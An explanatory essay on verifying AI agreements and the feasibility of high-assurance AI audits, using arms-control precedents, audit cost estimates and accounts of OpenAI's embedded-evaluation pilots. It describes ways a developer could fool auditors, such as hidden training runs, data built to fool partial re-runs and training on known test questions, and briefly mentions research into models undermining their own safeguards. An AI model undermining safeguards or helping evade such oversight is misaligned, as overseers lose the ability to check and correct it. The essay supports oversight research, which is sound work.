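Inspectors at Votkinsk could see only what left the plant. In early 1990, East Germany announced that it was destroying its SS-23 missiles, a type the treaty also banned. The United States had not known that East Germany had any. The Soviet Union had supplied 72 of them to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, and said it had done so before the treaty took effect. The American government concluded that the Soviets had negotiated in bad faith and probably violated the treaty. Hafemeister points out that American negotiators had never asked about such arrangements, partly because they did not want to discuss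 missiles that the United States shared with West Germany.

Hafemeister considers the six confirmed INF violations on the US government's list militarily insignificant and mostly the result of Soviet sloppiness. By Nitze's test, then, verification worked during those years.

INF monitoring at both gates ended on 31 May 2001, according to *Continuous Portal Monitoring under the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START)*, a fact sheet from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under START, a separate treaty on long-range weapons, but without the X-ray machine. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), the lack of inspections left the INF Treaty vulnerable to violation. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this, and the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty in August 2019.

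Monitoring a factory's gate suits missiles because they are large and must leave the factory to be useful. A model can leave through a network cable or on a portable drive, and it can also do harm where it is, by answering questions. Cankaya's sealed groups of servers are meant to recreate the factory gate by forcing all their traffic through one monitored link.

### Why an honest party may refuse inspectors

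The CargoScan dispute was an instance of a wider problem. Whatever reassures one side may expose the other. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, call this the transparency-security trade-off and explain it with a mathematical model of two states. One might secretly arm, and the other watches it. If we ignore the discount that states apply to future gains, the first state will keep to a deal when

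[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k.

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other state detects the programme if it has not yet succeeded. S is the most the other state can offer as a reward for compliance, G is what the weapons would be worth, and k is the cost of the programme. The left side is the reward a cheating state should expect to lose, and the right side is what it should expect to gain.

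Suppose λ is 5 per cent, S is 20, G is 60 and k is 1. The expected gain from cheating is then 2. If the other state has only a 2 per cent chance of detecting the programme, the expected loss is about 1.4, so cheating is worthwhile. If the chance is 10 per cent, the expected loss is 2.9, which exceeds the gain.

Inspections raise τ, but inspectors may also learn where their state should aim its bombs or whom it should recruit for a coup. If what they learn makes an attack attractive enough, their state will abandon the deal. Sometimes the openness needed to reassure one side would endanger the other, so no deal is possible.

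Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in three periods that together account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections because it feared they would reveal its weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The most successful agreement of the time limited large warships, which spies could count. During the Cold War, the superpowers mostly limited weapons that each could monitor without the other's help. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured other countries, which contributed to the 2003 war.

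*Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, or as a violation in itself, as nuclear non-proliferation rules do. A developer that is cheating could then not escape suspicion by refusing to cooperate. But an innocent developer may also refuse if it fears that an auditor will leak its training methods. Auditors should therefore offer a check that reveals less before they draw a conclusion from a refusal.

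The trade-off does not always prevent agreement. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can lead states that expect deception to take a calculated risk on an agreement with intensive verification.

#### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Designers of warhead inspections have worked on this trade-off for decades. Suppose a treaty requires a state to dismantle 100 warheads, and inspectors want to confirm that the sealed containers arriving at the plant hold them. Plutonium gives off neutrons and gamma rays, so detectors beside a container could provide good evidence. But the full readings could reveal secrets of the warhead's design.

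An information barrier takes readings, processes them inside a sealed box and shows inspectors only a green or red light. The computer in the box might check whether the container holds plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is low enough for weapons, and whether there is more than an agreed amount. American, Russian and IAEA experts worked on such systems between 1996 and 2002, but no state has used one to verify a treaty.

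As with network taps, each side may suspect the other of rigging the box, and the remedy is similar. The two sides could build several identical boxes and let the inspectors choose at random which to use and which to take apart. The inspectors could examine only the unused boxes, because the host would not release one that had measured a real warhead.

Even an accurate green light shows only that the container meets the agreed conditions, so the host could substitute a lump of plutonium for a warhead. In 2014, physicists at Princeton proposed comparing each item with a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors would send neutrons through each object into a separate set of detectors. The host would give both sets the same secret starting counts, chosen so that the neutrons passing through a genuine warhead would bring every detector to the same total. Inspectors who saw equal totals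 would know that the two objects matched but learn nothing about their design.

The inspectors would choose which set went behind which object. If the host had loaded one set to suit a fake, the inspectors would put that set behind the genuine warhead half the time, and the totals would come out wrong. Over five rounds, a cheating host would have a 1 in 32 chance of escaping detection.

Cankaya's small cluster is an information barrier for AI. It repeats sampled work and normally reports only whether it found a problem. Like the green light, it can confirm only that the work followed the agreed rule, so a dangerous model will pass if the rule doesn't cover what makes it dangerous.

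### Six layers of checking for AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Brundage co-wrote, is the most complete attempt to design a comparable system for AI. It covers rules on work that uses thousands of AI chips for months, and draws on published research and 18 interviews with experts. It divides verification into four tasks. For declared work, inspectors must confirm that developers produced their models and outputs as they say, and that those models have the properties the rules require. Inspectors must also check for undeclared work, both in known data centres and in hidden ones.

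Each of the six layers is supposed to accomplish all four tasks.

| Layer | What it would do | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Record traces of each chip's work for confidential analysis | Gives the fullest view of what chips do | Untrusted suppliers; insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
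| Analog sensors | Check that declared work accounts for the power used | Can be added to existing chips | Needs separate trusted clusters for analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Help and reward staff who report violations | Simple, with precedents | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Look for inconsistencies between accounts | Simple, with precedents | Some people lie well |
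| National intelligence | Use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | A state can do it without permission | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

The paper's central claim is that the layers are largely independent, so each could verify compliance by itself, and several together could catch violations that one missed. If each layer missed 30 per cent of violations and they failed independently, about 7 violations in 10,000 would get past all six.

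However, like audit teams that share software, some layers could fail together. A state that terrified its engineers would weaken both interviews and whistleblowing, and taps and sensors may depend on the same trusted clusters for analysis. In the worst case, anything that defeated one of the three technical layers would defeat all three, and the same would be true of the three layers that rely on people. The six layers would then miss 9 violations in 100, more than a hundred times as many as if they failed independently. The real figure is probably somewhere in between, and only tests could show where.

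The paper also lists problems that researchers still have to solve:

- confirming that a scanned chip matches its published design
- working out from intercepted data whether a cluster did only the work its owner declared
- spotting code or data that a developer has designed to fool a partial re-run
- predicting how fast a given job should run and how much power it should use
- building tamper-proof enclosures, and small clusters that both sides can secure

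The paper outlines a plausible solution to every difficulty it identifies, but expects that a determined state could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could start much sooner, though the paper rates their effectiveness as unclear. It also warns that verification could leak secrets, hold back innovation and concentrate power, and recommends limiting it to large-scale computing.

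#### Where the proposals are weakest

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and elsewhere, is one of eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare. Like the six-layer scheme, it includes inspectors, cameras, on-chip and off-chip checks, surprise inspections, a register of chip locations and protection for whistleblowers. Unlike that scheme, it also includes inspections of chip factories, licences built into chips' firmware, and official approval before a training run begins. The six-layer scheme has more ways to check work afterwards, such as re-running it and requiring reports on chip use.

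Koopmanschap and Barten sort all of these measures into three jobs: controlling what happens in monitored data centres, ensuring that new chips go only to such places, and finding chips that are already hidden. They find that most proposals concentrate on the first job, and they expect the third to fail first as the computing needed for a violation falls. If either of the first two failed, governments could take the drastic step of cutting the power to a monitored building or halting the few factories that make advanced chips, but they cannot cut the power to a building they have not found. If governments tracked every new chip, though, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when an agreement began.

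### What carries over to a private company?

Arms control assumes that no authority stands above the parties. If one state catches another cheating, it can protest, impose sanctions, rearm or leave the treaty. A company, by contrast, answers to governments that can investigate it and prosecute its executives, as happened with Volkswagen. An AAL-4 audit meant only for domestic regulators could rely on those powers, and it would have to defeat a cheater with a company's resources rather than a state's.

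This advantage disappears if the government is helping to hide something. It might depend on the company for military work, or want a rival to underestimate how advanced its AI is. The police, the courts and the intelligence agency would then be working against the auditors, and the government could order chip makers and cloud companies to falsify the records that auditors use to look for missing chips. The undeclared SS-23 missiles show how far such concealment can go, because the Soviet Union had placed them with allies and the Americans had their own reasons for not asking about them. The Chinese government might therefore put little trust in an AAL-4 certificate that satisfied the US government.

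Koopmanschap and Barten assume that governments carry out the measures properly. They do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

#### What AAL-4 would need from governments

Brundage and colleagues think AAL-4 would probably need governments to provide legitimacy, enforcement and access to national security information. It might also need representatives from more than one country and auditors with security clearances.

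Such an audit would also require things that private contracts cannot supply. Only a government could let inspectors into a building that the company denies owning, or promise not to prosecute an engineer for espionage if they told a foreign inspector about a hidden cluster. Governments would also have to agree in advance on how to respond to a violation, because detection without a response fails Nitze's test.

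A government that grants security clearances to auditors can also refuse or withdraw those clearances, so it can influence who audits the company and what they may publish. Using auditors from several countries would make it harder for one government to suppress a finding, but each of them could take secrets back to their own country.

### Where the United States and China stood in November 2026

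The US and Chinese governments had begun to talk about AI but had not publicly discussed inspecting each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported on the presidents' September summit. They met again in Shenzhen in November, and Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) summed up their positions on 19 November.

The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

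A promise that officers will consider an AI's targeting recommendations before approving them would be very hard to verify. The six layers of verification concentrate on large-scale use of AI chips, but a program that selects targets might need only a few. Even a complete record of its work would not show whether an officer had thought about a recommendation or simply approved it. A limit on the size of training runs would be much easier to check, because it concerns something inspectors can count.

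Attitudes could change quickly after a serious scare. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points to US-Soviet cooperation after the Cuban Missile Crisis and suggests that an AI-enabled terrorist attack or a near miss might have a similar effect. Governments would then want verification tools that already worked.

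## Why do the proposers say these levels are out of reach for now?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues, who proposed the levels, wrote that AAL-3 appeared "(at least) very difficult today" and AAL-4 "infeasible today". They wrote that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if "significant investments begin soon", but marked both dates as uncertain.

The pessimism is compatible with the dates because the dates depend on the investment. Someone might see a 40 per cent chance that the money will arrive in time and, if it does, a 25 per cent chance that AAL-3 will be ready by early 2027. They could fairly call that date possible while giving it a 10 per cent chance overall. Quoting the dates without the condition misrepresents research targets as forecasts.

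Several of the proposers work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations would benefit from more money for auditing. But an auditor looking for customers has little reason to say that it can't yet provide the highest levels of assurance.

### What is missing

Brundage and colleagues say three obstacles put these levels out of reach for now: completeness, continuous monitoring and the trade-off between transparency and security. More money would only partly remove each one. The rest depends on new research or on the agreement of people who could refuse.

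Establishing completeness needs the most new science. To account for all of a developer's chip use, auditors must predict how long each declared job should take and spot code or data designed to fool a partial re-run. Researchers have not solved either problem. Finding chips in an undeclared building needs less new science, but it requires a government's records and powers. Auditors cannot detect stolen weights by accounting for computing, so the proposers fall back on people who might disclose the theft.

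Large AI models often have many contributors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts 287 people credited on GPT-4, not including Microsoft's staff, 529 on Llama 3 and 1,254 on Gemini. A hidden run would probably need far fewer, because it could reuse code and data they had already prepared. The same paper warns that the number will fall as AI takes over engineering work, though some people will still have to build and maintain the data centres.

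Continuous monitoring depends mainly on the developer's consent. Banks and nuclear plants already host resident examiners, and a developer could already give an auditor a desk and an employee's permissions. Some research is also needed. Auditors can sometimes tell from a model's answers that its weights have changed, but the limits of this method are unclear. Brundage and colleagues add that there has been little research on detecting other changes from outside, such as new standing instructions to the model or a different filter on its answers.

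How hard the transparency-security trade-off is to resolve depends on whom the auditors distrust. If they trust the chip maker and the owner of the building, the remaining work is mostly engineering. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that today's enclaves are not practical for the most powerful models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a two-terabyte model needs at least 25 of them, and the protection must also cover the links between chips. If the auditors suspect the owner, they also need hardware that stays secure against an attacker who can take it apart, which is still a research problem. An easier option is to vet the auditors thoroughly and divide the most sensitive material among them, which takes money and consent but no new technology.

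AAL-3 is therefore closer than AAL-4, at least for one willing company. Resident auditors, background checks and whistleblower bounties, which all exist in other industries, would provide much of it. The main technical gap for AAL-3 is good compute accounting. AAL-4 requires hardware that a suspect owner cannot subvert.

### What an audit would cost

| Level | Estimated cost | Length of the work |
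|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000 to $600,000 | A few weeks to a few months |
| AAL-2 | About $1 million or more | Several months |
| AAL-3 and AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | Continuous |

Brundage and colleagues call these loose estimates with "very high uncertainty". They expect automation to reduce the cost and the initial spending on infrastructure to be spread over many audits. But they think auditors may need to spend more on computing as the stakes rise, which could cancel the savings.

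METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident suggests that computing costs can rise quickly. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, report that the team repeatedly had to ask OpenAI for more capacity, and that its limit rose from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The $400,000 of credit the team used would fall within the estimate for a whole AAL-1 audit, although OpenAI's own cost of providing it was probably lower. If a continuous audit examined ten incidents a year as closely, computing alone would cost $4 million at the same prices.

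The estimate is also weak because it gives one figure for both top levels, although AAL-4 adds several independent teams, attested hardware and the destruction of sample chips. A rough budget for our developer, with its 100,000 chips, shows how much these additions could cost, using assumed prices for labour, computing and monitoring devices.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Taking chips apart, one round | 299 chips at $30,000 | $9 million |
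| Re-running 1 per cent of a run of 10²⁶ operations | 700,000 chip-hours at $2 | $1.4 million |
| Three audit teams for a year | 45 people at $250,000 | $11.3 million |
| Monitoring devices, one for every 50 chips | 2,000 at $1,000 | $2 million |
| Monitoring devices, one for every chip | 100,000 at $1,000 | $100 million |

The first year would cost about $24 million with one device for every 50 chips, or about $122 million with one for every chip, though the devices would last for years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that precise checks may need a device on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them across the industry. Inspectors could use far fewer, perhaps one for each rack of servers, if they accepted larger errors.

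"Several million dollars" is therefore plausible for an AAL-3 auditor's fees but much too low for everything AAL-4 requires. Even the AAL-4 total is only about 4 per cent of the $3 billion that the chips would cost, so a leading developer could afford it. The harder problem is that the money for audits at these levels has to come from someone other than the developer, and nobody has yet agreed to provide it.

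### The research programme

Brundage and colleagues ask governments, philanthropists and frontier developers to fund research and pilots. Some of this work would make confidential testing efficient enough for full-size models and find ways for a developer to prove what a training run consisted of without revealing its methods. Other work would help auditors notice changes, using one-way links, devices attached to chips and better techniques for recognising a model from its answers.

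The proposers also want to use AI to speed up formal verification, which would make the audit tools more trustworthy. They want independent teams to attack those tools by forging attestations, evading the monitoring or building a hidden system. These attacks deserve priority, because without them nobody can estimate how often an AAL-4 audit would miss a developer determined to cheat.

The programme includes pilots of AAL-3 and later AAL-4 at the companies with the most advanced systems, since those companies will be the first to face the greatest risks. The early pilots would use existing methods, even ones that would be hard to extend to the whole industry, such as intensive vetting of every auditor. Later pilots would test the new tools in realistic conditions. The participants would publish what failed and what they still had to take on trust.

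### What had happened by December 2026

On 17 May 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI and the non-profit Center for AI Safety brought together more than 100 researchers and engineers for the AViD (Assurance and Verification of AI Development) workshop. The organisers' recap, *AViD Workshop 2026*, says that many of the methods discussed were not ready for use at scale, but that participants repeatedly described stronger assurance as becoming technically feasible.

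Zero-knowledge proofs had improved the most. Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described two years of work that had narrowed the gap between running a model and proving what it did. According to the recap, it is increasingly plausible that developers will be able to prove a frontier model's answers in real time in the coming years. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype that checks answers by recomputing them and allows for the small differences that arise when chips repeat the same work. Other researchers had begun to identify the type of work a chip was doing from its power use.

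Most of this concerns models that are answering questions. The recap lists evidence about training, such as how much computing a run used, as a direction for future research, though two groups were already trying to extend zero-knowledge proofs to cover it. Our developer's claim is about training, so the tools its auditors need most are less advanced.

The published signs of investment were modest. The recap mentions small research grants with quick decisions, an incubator for new organisations, and three organisations hiring people to build prototypes. Another funder offered $10,000 for each winning proposal, plus help with finding money and a team. This funding could start a field, but it is far less than it would take to pay for devices on 100,000 chips.

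#### Do any of the pilots count as AAL-3?

The pilots closest to AAL-3 began at OpenAI. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, following a similar pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research and METR, as well as Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, both new to this kind of work at the company. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

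Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the pilot's terms in unusual detail and says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce's staff will review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

| What AAL-3 requires | What Transluce agreed |
|---|---|
| An engagement of several years | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
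| Full access to all models | A handful of models, at least one of them used only inside OpenAI |
| Authority to examine any system, process or decision | Selected tests, transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on requests for more |
| Payment from somebody other than the company | No payment, but OpenAI provides computing, devices and workspace |
| An oversight body that sees unredacted reports and can inspect the audit | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings |

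The arrangements in the last two rows come closest to AAL-3, though the committee belongs to the organisation under review. OpenAI also approves each person Transluce sends and can ask for redactions. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, the models outsiders know least about.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' safeguards. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This matters a great deal to anyone who presumes deception, because interviews can contradict the company's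 account, and the rule gives the company a say over whether the public hears the contradiction. Apollo may, however, report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks this arrangement looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to begin it, but argues that it falls short of Altman's pledge.

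None of these pilots is an AAL-3 audit. Each covers a part of OpenAI that the company agreed to open, and the auditors would not learn of a training run outside that part. Apollo's comes closest to AAL-2, since it lasts for months and includes records and conversations with staff, but it does not examine the company's security or its release decisions. The double-blind test of a Gemini model protected both sides' secrets but did not address whether the evidence was complete. Brundage has said that AVERI plans its own audit pilots, and describes the aim as going "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100".

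Transluce should finish in mid-January 2027, and it has agreed with OpenAI that they intend to follow up with a more complete assessment early that year. The earlier estimate was that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027. That date has almost certainly slipped, since the pilots due to produce results then were never meant to reach AAL-3.

### How other estimates compare

| Source | What would have to be ready | Estimate |
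|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 | AAL-4 as a whole | Possibly late 2027, given prompt investment |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, June 2025 | Secure processors and tamper-proof enclosures added to existing chips or servers | 1 to 3 years of work |
| The same | New chips with stronger security, in use across most of the industry | 2 to 5 years of work |
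| *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025 | Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Relatively little preparation |
| The same | Secure chips, network taps and sensors that a state could not get around | No date; substantial progress needed first |

The estimates in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* are measured from the start of serious work. If that work had begun in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues published their dates, devices added to existing chips would be ready between January 2027 and January 2029, and new chips between January 2028 and January 2031. AAL-4 by late 2027 was therefore possible only with the added devices, and only if the work went reasonably quickly. If serious work begins now, the earliest date for those devices is December 2027, and the rest of the audit would still have to be built around them.

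*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which Brundage also co-wrote, gives no date for the technical layers. That seems wiser than setting one, because the paper lists unsolved problems whose difficulty nobody can yet judge. The date for AAL-4 is better read as the best case.

### Could it go faster?

Some researchers think these timetables are based on the wrong kind of technology. Cankaya's design for rival states avoids chips that both sides must trust, so it would not have to wait for a new generation of chips. At the AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND outlined another approach, which starts from proofs about what is in a chip's memory and would need no changes to data centre hardware.

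In a simple version, the auditors could fill the chip's memory with random numbers, then send a new random number and ask the chip for a fingerprint of its memory and the new number together. Random numbers cannot be compressed, so a chip that answers correctly has no room left for a hidden model. The developer might cheat by keeping the numbers on another machine and fetching them when asked. But an H100 can read its whole memory in a few hundredths of a second, while a fast network link would take more than a second to deliver the same data, so the auditors could set a time limit. They would also have to challenge all the chips at once, or one chip could answer for another. An undeclared chip nearby might still help the developer cheat, so this method also needs a complete list of chips.

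Formal verification could also take less time than the older estimates assumed. Adam Chlipala of MIT argued at the workshop that making proofs easier to write could do much to eliminate flaws in software and hardware, and AI systems have become very good at writing proofs that a computer can check. This should shorten the time it takes to design a security module or a network tap. It will help less with manufacturing and installing 100,000 of them, or with showing that the factory followed the design.

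The sceptics rely less on technical obstacles. Their strongest point is that access depends on the developer's consent, and the OpenAI pilots support it. OpenAI could have granted employee-level access without new technology, but it chose to grant less. The White House accord leaves such choices to the companies, and the Illinois law will not require audits until 2028.

Auditors are also scarce. Assigning three teams of 15 to each of five leading developers would take 225 specialists, none of whom should have a stake in the company they audit. Apollo's pilot has six people, and METR appears in almost every published example of deep outside access to a frontier developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of AI companies could take narrow technical roles under a fully independent lead auditor. They also want an accreditation scheme with several grades, so that the number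 of auditors can grow without lowering quality.

Auditors also need something to audit against. Existing laws mostly require developers to have a safety policy but specify little of what it must contain, so an auditor with complete access might only be able to confirm that a company had kept its own promises. The example AAL-3 conclusion refers to training runs above "the agreed threshold", but governments and companies have not agreed on one. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses the related problem of getting useful results now that companies have promised access. Methods also need to keep pace, but Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the ways of testing them.

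The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The optimists mostly describe how to check declared work in known data centres, and they may well be right that this could come within a few years. The sceptics explain why no company has yet let auditors look wherever they like. Better technology would let a company prove more while revealing less, which would weaken one excuse for refusing, but it would not oblige anybody to agree.

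### Protections that need not wait

Auditors can make some kinds of deception much harder without reaching AAL-3. The simplest protection is a private set of test questions, which Brundage and colleagues already expect at AAL-1. A developer cannot train its model to pass questions it has never seen. However, it can record any questions that auditors send through its ordinary service, so auditors should add new ones each time and compare the model's results on the old and new questions. If a model refused 90 per cent of 400 dangerous requests from last year's test but only 70 per cent of 400 equally dangerous new ones, the gap would be about seven times what chance would typically produce. That would suggest that somebody had trained the model on the old requests.

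Auditors can also check that the model they tested is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues included this check in AAL-2, which they expected to be feasible by the middle of 2026. Developers have their own reason to want it, because it would also reveal tampering by a rogue employee. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype that signs a model's answers so that anyone can trace them to a particular set of weights. That would make it hard to show auditors one model and sell another, though it would not reveal an undeclared model.

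For undeclared models, the methods available soonest, such as interviews and whistleblower programmes, depend on people. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, so that a company cannot easily stop one person from coming forward. If all employees attend, doing so does not draw suspicion to anyone.

Auditors can also publish what a company would not show them. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI approved or declined, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. If every auditor did this, readers could compare companies and notice when one shared all of its training logs except those from a single cluster.
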